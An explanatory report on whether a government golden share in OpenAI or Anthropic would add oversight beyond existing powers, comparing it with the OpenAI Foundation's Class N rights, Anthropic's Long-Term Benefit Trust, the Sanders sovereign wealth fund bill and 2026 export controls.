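# Combining a government veto with nonprofit or trust control of an AI lab

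## What a government special share is and how it differs from foundation or trust control

A special share, or golden share, is a share in a company, often a single one, that lets a government block listed decisions regardless of the size of its economic stake. Governments have mostly kept such shares in companies they once owned, such as telephone networks, airports and arms makers. In 2026 American politicians began to discuss government shares in the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, already have unusual controllers. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors of OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. If a government also held a special share in either company, that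 company would have two controllers with different powers and possibly different aims.

As of early December 2026, there is no report of any government holding a special share in OpenAI or Anthropic. The US government does own stakes in many other companies, and *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026) put the number at 40 in October. But in November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still described public ownership of AI developers as something proposed, including in a Senate bill and an offer by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). The ideas then in circulation were mostly about money rather than a veto. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) describes both Senator Bernie Sanders and President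 Trump as wanting the public to capture part of AI's windfall.

### The British origin

The special share came into wide use in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state companies to private investors, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's briefing *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*. An early case was Amersham International, a maker of radioactive materials privatised in February 1982. The energy secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament that the special share had protected Amersham from takeover while it adjusted to the private sector (Hansard, 1988). Parkinson thought the protection was no longer necessary and gave the share up. By late 1987 the government had special shares in twelve privatised companies, including British Telecom and Rolls-Royce (Hansard, *Golden Shares*, 1987). France, Italy, Spain and other countries adopted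 their own versions.

The rights attached to a special share varied by company because each company's articles of association (the British counterpart of an American charter) set them out separately. At the carmaker Jaguar, the government had only a narrow right to veto changes to the articles' 15% limit on any one shareholder's stake, which lasted until the end of 1990, as a minister explained in Hansard (1986). Its rights at the telecoms company Cable and Wireless were much broader. Cable & Wireless Communications' *Privatisation History* describes one share, issued in 1983, that carried no vote at general meetings. But the company needed the government's prior written consent to wind itself up voluntarily, dispose of a material part of its assets, create shares with different voting rights, or change certain of its articles. Decisions that a company may not take without a named holder's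 approval are called consent matters. The government sold its last ordinary shares in Cable and Wireless in December 1985 but kept the special share, and with it the power to block these decisions, until February 2002.

A particular office exercised the government's rights under these arrangements. According to a list in Hansard (1985), the energy secretary did so at Amersham and the Treasury did so at Cable and Wireless.

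### Four kinds of power

Discussions of government shares in AI companies tend to run together four things: owning equity, appointing directors, blocking decisions and ordering them.

CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* defines equity as ownership of part of a company and a claim on its future profits. Equity often comes with votes, but it doesn't necessarily bring much control. In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and became its largest single shareholder (Klaassen, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, 2026). By July 2026 the stake was worth $42 billion, according to Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026). But the other shareholders together own about nine times as many shares and can outvote the government.

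The main power of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's Trust is to appoint directors. An appointer can choose people who share its outlook and replace them if they disappoint, but the directors make the decisions while they serve.

The purpose of a special share is to give a government blocking power. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study by an economics consultancy for the European Commission, divides governments' special rights into two groups. Some restrict who may own the company, through caps on shareholdings or vetoes over changes of ownership. Others give the government a say in management, through approval of strategic decisions or seats on the board. Some special shares combine vetoes with board appointments. According to ECGI, the golden share that the US government obtained in U.S. Steel in June 2025 includes both. The two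 powers work differently, though, and a designer can grant either one alone.

The power to order a company to make a particular decision is the rarest one for an outsider to have. Delaware law, which governs both AI companies, makes the board responsible for managing the business, so a shareholder who wants something done must ordinarily persuade the directors or replace them. A government can order a company to act, but it does so as a regulator under a statute and doesn't need a share.

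### A small example

Suppose a company named Larkfield has five directors and 1,000 ordinary shares, all owned by investors. A trust elects three directors and the investors elect two. The government owns one special share, which pays no dividend and carries no vote. Larkfield's charter requires the government's consent for a sale of the company, a move of its headquarters abroad, or any change to the list of matters that need consent.

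A foreign buyer offers $50,000 a share when the shares are worth $40,000. All five directors and the holders of 950 shares are in favour, but the government blocks the sale by refusing its consent. The investors miss out on a gain of $10 million, while the government loses nothing because it has no money in the company.

Now suppose the government wants Larkfield to accept a domestic offer of $42,000 a share instead. The directors think the price is too low and do not put the offer to a vote. The government has nothing to refuse, so its share is no use. Nor can it use the share to make Larkfield hire more security staff, release a product or dismiss its chief executive.

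| Holder at Larkfield | Claim on profits | Elects directors | Can stop a sale | Can order ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | All of it | Two of five | Yes, by voting against it | No |
| Trust | None | Three of five | Only through the directors it elects | No |
| Government | None | None | Yes, by refusing consent | No |
| Board | None | None | Yes, by not proposing it | Yes |

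The first two items on Larkfield's list depend on the third. Without it, the investors and directors could amend the charter to delete the list and then sell. The consent that Cable and Wireless needed to change its articles gave the same protection.

A veto is better suited to keeping a company as it is than to changing it, but in practice the line between blocking and ordering is less clear than the table suggests. If Larkfield badly wants the foreign sale, a minister can offer consent in return for a promise, such as keeping a laboratory open for ten years. This leverage lasts only while the company wants something on the list. The wording of the list can also turn a veto into something close to an order. A clause that bars Larkfield from closing its laboratory without consent is formally a veto, but in effect it obliges the company to keep running the laboratory. The U.S. Steel share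 includes a right of roughly this kind over the relocation of assets.

There is decent evidence that vetoes over ownership have had large effects. Until 1995, the British government's special shares in privatised water and electricity companies prevented any shareholder from controlling more than 15% of the votes. Oxera found that within two years of the shares lapsing, all but one of the twelve regional electricity companies had merged or found a buyer, and shareholders received substantial premiums over the earlier market price. The first bid for a water company came after two months. The evidence on company performance is much weaker. Oxera compared six companies that were or had been subject to special rights, including Volkswagen, with similar companies elsewhere, and the results were mixed. Oxera still concluded, relying on earlier academic work, that special rights tend to hurt performance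 in the long run.

### Three legal forms built around a purpose

The foundation and the Trust also differ from Larkfield's government in that each exists to serve a written purpose, and the companies they oversee exist partly to serve one too. The law provides three forms for organizations with such a purpose, and each form allows different people to go to court over the purpose.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code allows an ordinary company to describe its purpose as any lawful activity. A public benefit corporation is also for-profit, but its charter must name at least one specific public benefit. The Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. The benefit named in Anthropic's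 charter is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run.

Only shareholders can sue over this balancing duty. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, listing would lower the threshold from $20 billion to $2 million. Shareholders who can sue would still find it hard to win, because directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. A government that held only one special share would almost certainly be unable to sue either, since the share would be a negligible part of the total and, because nobody trades it, would have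 no obvious market value.

A charitable foundation is a nonprofit that holds its assets for a charitable purpose and has no owners to receive its profits. It can be a trust or, like the OpenAI Foundation, a corporation. For trusts, the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026) treats religious, scientific, literary and educational purposes as charitable, and it allows the purpose to be changed only through set procedures. The state attorney general usually enforces a charity's purpose on behalf of the public, which is why the attorneys general of California and Delaware have a role at OpenAI. Under a 2012 text of the Delaware Code, the person who created a charitable trust may also sue or designate someone else to do so. Ordinary citizens generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose.

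A purpose trust serves a declared purpose, which does not have to be charitable, and needs no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries complain when trustees fail in their duties, so a purpose trust needs someone else to do this. The Delaware Code provides for an "enforcer". The trust's terms may name the enforcer, and a court can appoint one if they do not. The terms may also give one person the exclusive right to sue.

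Anthropic's Trust is of this type. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design it, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its purpose mirrors the company's and that two parties can enforce the Trust: the company it oversees, and groups of that company's stockholders who have held a large enough part of the equity for long enough. A special share alone would not let a government enforce the Trust. The government could do so if it bought enough equity and held it for long enough, or if the Trust's terms or a court made it an enforcer.

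A special share has no mission unless its drafters write one in. In Hansard (1995), a British minister, Sir George Young, told Parliament that it was not possible to define in advance when the government would use its special shares. Trustees who block something can at least be asked whether doing so served the mission. It is much less clear what standard a court would use to judge a refusal under a share like the British ones.

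### Where the two kinds of control meet

The foundation and the Trust influence decisions mainly by choosing the people who make them. A government with a special share could refuse consent to something those people had already decided. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust's shares give it a right to notice of certain major actions, but not a right to refuse them.

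If one of these companies considered merging with a rival, directors chosen by the foundation or the Trust would decide whether to propose the merger, and the shareholders might then have to vote on it. If mergers require government consent under the special share, the government would decide last. Every party must approve, so adding a special share can only reduce the number of mergers that go through. That is attractive to anyone who mainly fears a reckless sale, but less so if the company needs to act quickly, for example to raise money or reorganise after a crisis, and one of the two controllers refuses.

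The harder cases arise when the veto covers the other controller's own powers. If appointing a chief executive required government consent, the Trust could elect new directors and they could choose a new chief executive, but the government could reject their choice. A list of consent matters like the one at Cable and Wireless would go further, because it included the creation of shares with different voting rights. Anthropic created such a class of shares, Class T, to give the Trust its power over the board. If a government had held a special share on those terms at the time, Anthropic would have needed its consent to establish the Trust.

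The two powers can also fail to apply to the same decision. Suppose a lab's directors hold back a new model because they think it dangerous, and the government wants it released. The government can't use its special share to force the release, because there is no proposal to refuse, though it may be able to apply pressure by other means. If the directors instead decide to release the model, the government can use the share to stop them only if releases are on its list of decisions it can veto. The foundation or the Trust can replace the directors, but the model may already be out by then.

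## Deciding whether a special share adds anything to existing government powers

None of the three proposals that dominated the American debate in 2026 would create a special share. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of every large AI company. President Trump spoke of a partnership between the companies and the public, and OpenAI offered the government 5% of its equity. Anyone who wants to give the government a veto is therefore proposing something new, and has to show that it would stop decisions the government cannot already stop.

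### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill would put a one-time tax on companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, which they would pay in newly issued stock. Each company would owe enough shares to give the government 50% ownership. A company with 1,000 shares would issue another 1,000 to a public fund, so the existing owners would keep their shares but own only half of the company. If the company later issued 100 shares to its employees, it would owe the fund 100 more.

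The fund's shares would carry votes. A new seven-member body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast them and would have to elect as many directors as the votes allowed. The President would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's approval, from lists supplied by congressional leaders. No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party.

The bill contains no separate veto, but giving the fund half of the votes comes close to one. Delaware law ordinarily requires a majority of all outstanding votes for a merger or a charter amendment, so a holder of 50% can defeat either. Directors, however, by default need only more votes than their rivals, so at an ordinary company the fund could fill every seat whenever some of the other shareholders failed to vote. The bill could therefore give the government more than the "equal representation" on each board that Senator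 Sanders promised in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*.

The bill would change OpenAI and Anthropic far more than a special share would. It would give the government half of every class of shares. Read literally, that includes the Class T shares through which the Trust elects Anthropic's directors and the Class N shares that give the OpenAI Foundation its control. The government's fund would then hold as many of those shares as the Trust or the foundation does, and neither could elect a director over the fund's opposition. The bill would also bar an AI company from sharing a director with any organization that is not an AI company, so nobody could sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The fund's directors would pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even where these conflicted with a public benefit corporation's duty to balance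 interests.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Sanders says the American people must be able to slow AI down. His bill may frustrate that aim, because it forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate competing companies. The commission could probably vote to hold back one lab, but it is much less clear that it could hold back all of them together.

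Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Trump's remarks and OpenAI's offer

Trump's comments were much vaguer. He told reporters on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public" and said of the AI companies that he had "spoken to all of them" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He was talking about sharing in the companies' success and did not mention votes, board seats or a veto.

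NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) values the proposed stake at $42.6 billion, based on investors' $852 billion valuation of the company in March. Under the plan, other leading American AI companies would also give 5% of their equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. CTV News reports that Altman had discussed the idea with Trump and the commerce and treasury secretaries. The reports describe a claim on profits and don't mention votes, board seats or a veto. Even if the shares carried ordinary votes, 5% would be too little to block anything alone.

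In July, Axios reported in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that the talks were very preliminary and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Their status since then is unclear, and no agreement had become public by early December.

| Proposal | Stake | Votes | Board seats | Veto | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | 50% | Yes | As many as the votes allow | None as such, but half the votes can defeat a merger | Before the Senate, unlikely to pass |
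| Trump's remarks | Not specified | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No known terms |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No known agreement |

Anthropic does not appear to have made a similar offer. An unnamed person, not the company, told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks with the White House about a stake, as PYMNTS notes. Anthropic's policy papers have mentioned national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and Sanders quotes this approvingly. But a July comparison of the proposals by GeekWire (2026) lists Anthropic's preferred approach as taxes on AI companies, with no equity.

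Academic supporters of public ownership have not asked for a special share either. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, Avi-Yonah (2026) discusses a plan by Bearer-Friend and Polcz under which the government would take equity in proportion to existing share classes. They consider it an advantage that companies would not have to create a new kind of security.

### Equity without control at Intel

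The government's shareholding in Intel shows how little control a large stake can bring. The government acquired its 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Intel described the government as a passive owner, with no board seat and no special right to information. By also agreeing to vote with Intel's board on most matters, the government gave up most of the influence that a shareholder of that size would normally have.

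Intel is one example, and SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum software company, is another. According to the Cato Institute, the Commerce Department took what it called a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in SandboxAQ in return for a $500 million award.

Wu asks which forms of ownership redistribute AI's gains and which strengthen public oversight. The two aims need different tools. A passive stake like the government's in Intel can fund dividends to the public but adds almost no oversight. A special share with no claim on profits raises no money, so its value depends entirely on which decisions it lets the government block.

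### What Washington can already block

The government showed in June 2026 that it could stop the release of a model without owning any part of the company. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models to keep them away from foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended access to the models in response. According to PYMNTS, the department had been concerned about the models' safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June.

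A special share would probably have added little here. It might even have been weaker than the order, because Anthropic had by then released one of the two models, Fable 5.

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the wider release. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, points out that the pre-release framework in Trump's executive order of 2 June also asks, but does not require, companies to submit advanced models for a 30-day government review. Still, a company may find it hard to refuse such requests when the Commerce Department has just demonstrated its powers. An analysis in Lawfare in October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the arrangement works as a licensing system whatever its formal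 status.

Congress may put these powers on a firmer footing. In December the newsletter Transformer described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations of models but no binding federal safety standards.
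- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Existing laws already cover some sales of companies. The President can prohibit a foreign takeover that threatens national security, on the advice of an interagency committee called CFIUS. The antitrust agencies can ask a court to stop a merger that would reduce competition.

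These powers have gaps. Export controls depend on a foreigner getting access to the technology, so they are poorly suited to dangers that arise inside the United States, such as a lab's own use of an unreleased model. A company can refuse a request if it is willing to accept the consequences. Neither CFIUS nor the antitrust agencies could ordinarily object if an American investor with no other AI business bought a lab.

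### The case for a share

Senator Sanders makes the broadest case for giving the government power inside the companies. He argues that billionaires will otherwise decide AI's future in private, and he wants the government to have enough power to stop harmful corporate decisions and promote policies that benefit the public. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, also defend public stakes, arguing that critics overlook their "civic dividends". Only part of Sanders's argument applies to a special share, which can block a policy but cannot push for one.

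A better argument for a special share is that safety rules mostly cover models, while some of the most important decisions about a lab concern the company. Suppose a lab agrees to sell its research division and its best model to an American hedge fund that has no safety staff. The model has passed every test, and the buyer is neither foreign nor a competitor. A regulator with power only over releases would have no grounds to object until the fund tried to release something, and the fund might prefer to use the model privately. A special share that covered the disposal of material assets, as the British one at Cable and Wireless did, would let the government block the sale.

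A share is also more durable than the arrangements of June 2026. Courts treat a charter as a contract, so if amending the list of consent matters also requires the government's consent, the company cannot withdraw on its own. A voluntary framework lasts only as long as both sides want it, and the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic's models within three weeks.

Openness is another argument for a special share. Delaware companies file their charters with the state, so investors could read which decisions needed the government's consent before they bought shares. By contrast, The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters that a government stake before the companies list on the stock market could ease investors' worries about regulation.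 A short list of decisions requiring consent might do the same, but the share would bind only the company, and the government could still use export controls.

### The case against a share

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objects that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way. He fears that a government with direct control of AI would use it to "curate reality" by rewriting history, spying on citizens and enforcing political conformity. *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, from the free-market think tank R Street, raises a similar concern that the models' answers might be changed to suit the President.

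A narrow special share would not give the government this kind of control, because a veto over sales and relocation includes no right to decide what a model tells its users. The danger is that the government could demand other concessions in exchange for its consent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that it does want things from these companies. Administrations also change, so people who like the idea of the current President holding a veto may not want the next one to have it.

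R Street argues that even a minority stake becomes a means of control once politics is involved, and cites three European cases. All three involve ordinary equity, although R Street calls it a "golden share", so they are only indirect evidence about a veto.

The most relevant case is the carmaker Renault, whose board wanted to keep one vote per share in 2015, when a new French law gave double votes to long-term shareholders such as the state. The government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15% to almost 20%, and defeated the board's resolution. This supports the worry that a government with blocking power will use it to protect its own influence.

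The other two cases are weaker. R Street blames the German government's stake in Deutsche Telekom for Germany's slow broadband and contrasts the country with Scandinavia, but the Norwegian and Swedish governments also kept large stakes in their former telephone monopolies. At Airbus, French and German leaders fought over which country would bear the job cuts after the A380 airliner fell two years behind schedule. But Airbus grew into a serious rival to Boeing, and R Street accepts that the company's record is mixed.

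A different objection is that the government would be both regulator and owner. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that a government which profits from AI companies has a reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and promote AI even where it is a poor fit. Their example is Norway, which in their view has become less willing to act on climate change because its wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. The sums in the American proposals are large enough to matter. Senator Sanders's office values his fund at $7 trillion, so a safety rule that reduced the companies' value by 1% would cost the fund $70 billion. With a 5% stake in OpenAI, the public would lose $426 million if the company's value fell by 1%.

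This objection is strong against equity but weak against a special share with no economic rights, because with such a share the government would not lose money by regulating the company. A designer who accepts the objection should keep the veto separate from any public wealth fund. Sanders and Schneier themselves want to separate the money from the oversight, using taxes to share the wealth and publicly run AI models to compete with private ones. They do not oppose public control as such, and *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning the labs into government agencies if they fail financially. A veto without equity also has a drawback, because the government loses no money by refusing and so has less reason to be careful.

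The objection that a special share duplicates existing powers depends more than any other on how the share is worded. Axios found it unclear what a stake would achieve beyond a closer relationship between the labs and the government. If the share requires government consent for model releases and foreign takeovers, it mostly repeats powers that the government already has or may soon get, while giving the company another approval to wait for. The Forrester analyst expected other governments to demand similar arrangements in return for access to their markets. A lab subject to several government vetoes would find it much harder to reorganise in a crisis.

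### A test for the designer

Before drafting a special share, a designer should be able to name one realistic decision that the share would stop and existing law would not. Several obvious candidates fail this test.

| Decision | Who can already stop it | What a special share would add |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | The Commerce Department, if foreigners would get access; a new regulator, if Congress creates one | Little |
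| Selling the company to a foreign buyer | The President, on national security grounds | Little |
| Merging with an American rival | A court, on competition grounds | A veto on other grounds |
| Selling the company to an American buyer that is not a rival | Usually no federal official | A veto |
| Ending the Trust's power to elect Anthropic's directors | No federal official | A veto |

The last row is probably the strongest case for a special share. If everyone whose approval Anthropic's rules require agreed to amend the charter and abolish the Trust's role, control of the company would change immediately, without a sale, an export or a new model. A special share that covered this amendment would give the government a say in it, and would protect the Trust rather than compete with it.

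A designer also has to explain why the government should hold its veto through a share rather than a law. The Federal Communications Commission must approve a change in who controls a broadcasting licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must approve a change in who controls a nuclear plant. Congress could impose the same requirement on AI labs. A law would apply to every lab equally and could set out grounds for refusal and a right of appeal. But a willing company could issue a share without waiting for Congress. The government might also ask for one in return for something the company needs. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* notes that the government obtained its share in U.S. Steel as part of approving a merger.

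It is harder to show that a special share would add anything at OpenAI, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware might already be able to object if the foundation tried to give up its control of OpenAI Group.

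## The rights the OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general already hold

The OpenAI Foundation already owns something close to a special share. Its Class N shares let it choose the directors of OpenAI Group and carry a list of decisions that require the foundation's consent, much like the British government's list at Cable and Wireless. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have weaker rights. They get advance notice of certain changes and can go to court. A government that took a special share in OpenAI would be adding its rights to those of all three, and depending on the terms, it might need the foundation's approval first.

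These rights date from a restructuring that took effect on 28 October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business and limiting the nonprofit to charitable work in areas such as health care and education. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, meaning all of humanity. Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and the nonprofit stayed in control.

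OpenAI made about 20 commitments in return for the two attorneys general not objecting. They appear in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) and, with small differences, in Jennings's Statement of No Objection. OpenAI Group's charter also contains some of them.

### Appointing and removing directors

The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains. No other shareholder can appoint directors, but the others do have some power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the original plan, cites a charter clause that lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

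Such a vote would be hard to win against the foundation's wishes. When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation cannot block a two-thirds vote alone, because that takes just over a third of the shares. But if it voted to keep a director, removal would require about 90% of the shares it did not own. That would have to include Microsoft's shares and more than four-fifths of the 47% held by employees, former employees and other investors.

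The foundation's percentage stake has probably fallen since. Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September, up from $130 billion at the restructuring. That would be about 23% of the company at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Each new issue of shares to investors makes a removal slightly easier but does not affect the foundation's right to appoint, which comes from the Class N shares rather than the size of its stake.

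OpenAI Group has nine directors, if nobody has left since two joined in July 2026. Investors could therefore remove three in a year, and the foundation would choose the replacements. They would need more than a year to remove a majority.

OpenAI bylaws adopted in October 2025 require a vote of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive; previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account comes from an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, as reported in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) by Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter.

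Sam Altman is the only employee on the board, so six of the other eight directors would have to vote against him. If only five were willing, the foundation could get round the rule by replacing one of the other three. The five and the two foundation directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board would make up seven of the foundation's eleven directors, which would be enough if the foundation decides by simple majority. The foundation still has control over the chief executive, but it is less direct than before.

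### What OpenAI Group cannot do without the foundation

Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group needs the foundation's prior written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of its charter that states its mission;
- agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers a merger or sale of the whole company;
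- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue shares that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for one existing class, Class B, including when the company uses it to pay for an acquisition;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder disproportionately.

The last item protects the others, as its counterpart did at Cable and Wireless.

The list mostly covers who controls the company and what the company is for. It leaves out selling shares that give holders no say over directors, signing contracts with governments, and moving the headquarters. If the foundation dislikes such a decision, its remedy is to replace the directors.

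The list would also affect a government's special share. If the share came with a right to elect a director, the foundation would have to approve it under the fifth item. A government veto over the foundation's choice of directors would plainly harm the Class N holder, so the sixth item would apply. It is less clear whether the sixth item would cover a share that only let the government block foreign takeovers. The foundation could still refuse a takeover it disliked, but the government could block one the foundation wanted. A Delaware judge might have to decide whether that counts as disproportionate harm.

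The foundation's rights last as long as it holds Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give those shares up. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control. If so, the foundation would have to notify both attorneys general before agreeing to it.

### The power to halt a release

The foundation's veto over models comes from a contract, not from its shares. Its board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. Under the memorandum, OpenAI Group and the foundation must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

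The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He may attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings as an observer. He also receives the information its directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety and security.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's May 2026 testimony in the Musk case that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is more than many boards could show, but Kolter was a witness in a case against OpenAI, and the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

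It is also unclear how far the power extends. OpenAI has not published the contract, the 2024 resolution that set out the committee's authority, or its definition of "safety and security". The memorandum covers the development of models as well as their deployment, so the committee should have a say over training and internal use. But the memorandum expressly allows the committee to halt only releases.

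### The mission-only rule

Directors of a public benefit corporation must usually balance shareholders' profits against other interests. OpenAI Group's charter suspends that duty on questions of safety and security. On those questions, directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity.

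Suppose delaying a model by three months would reduce the risk of a serious accident and cost $2 billion in revenue. Directors under the ordinary duty could count the lost revenue as a reason against the delay, but OpenAI's rule requires its directors to disregard the shareholders' loss. They could still argue that the revenue would serve the mission, for instance by paying for safety research or keeping OpenAI ahead of a less careful rival. The mission is broad enough that a determined board could probably justify most decisions under it, so the rule's effect depends heavily on who the directors are.

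The ordinary duty applies to decisions outside safety and security. Not For Private Gain argues that the rule should also have covered other decisions in which profit and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar at Tufts University, criticizes public benefit corporations more generally for letting the board itself decide how to weigh the different interests and what to report about them.

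The foundation has a financial interest of its own. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or roughly 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation receives.

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the committee to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. OpenAI presents the foundation's equity as a strength because the foundation's resources grow with the company.

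### What the attorneys general can do

Neither attorney general can simply refuse consent to a decision. Most of what they obtained is information. The foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group;
- a change to the company's mission;
- a charter amendment that ends the foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights;
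- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California (this one is in the California memorandum only).

The foundation must also notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority. Members of its board must be available to meet with that office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff must be available every quarter.

Other commitments are promises that a court could enforce. OpenAI Group must have a majority of independent directors, publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs free of charge. Within a year of the restructuring, the foundation had to have a second director who did not sit on OpenAI Group's board. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes under the California memorandum, which ends only if both sides agree in writing. The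 memorandum sets no penalties, so a judge would have to choose the remedy.

The promise to stay in California is weaker than it looks because the directors' legal duties and the foundation's ability to advance its mission take precedence over it.

The attorneys general come closest to having a veto when they use the notice period to sue. The foundation's directors owe legal duties to the mission and the public, so if they were about to approve a sale that betrayed the mission, an attorney general could use the 21 days to ask a court to stop them. In California, a notice that omits required information does not count as filed, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense. The threat of a lawsuit may be enough, since OpenAI abandoned its original plan without a court ruling against it. Still, an attorney general has to persuade a judge to block a sale, which the holder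 of a special share would not need to do.

These rights also have gaps. A sale of OpenAI Group's research division would need the foundation's approval as a sale of material assets, but it would require notice to the attorneys general only if it amounted to a change of control. The foundation must notify the attorneys general before consenting to a move out of California, yet such a move is not on the list of matters that require its consent. The attorneys general also get no notice of model releases. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle act if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they might find out only afterwards.

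### How the agreements have worked

Critics doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers independently. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were almost identical and that the foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. OpenAI says shared directors avoid "fragmented governance", a reasonable aim for a company that has to act quickly. But the overlap means that the foundation directors who are supposed to replace OpenAI Group's directors would mostly be replacing themselves.

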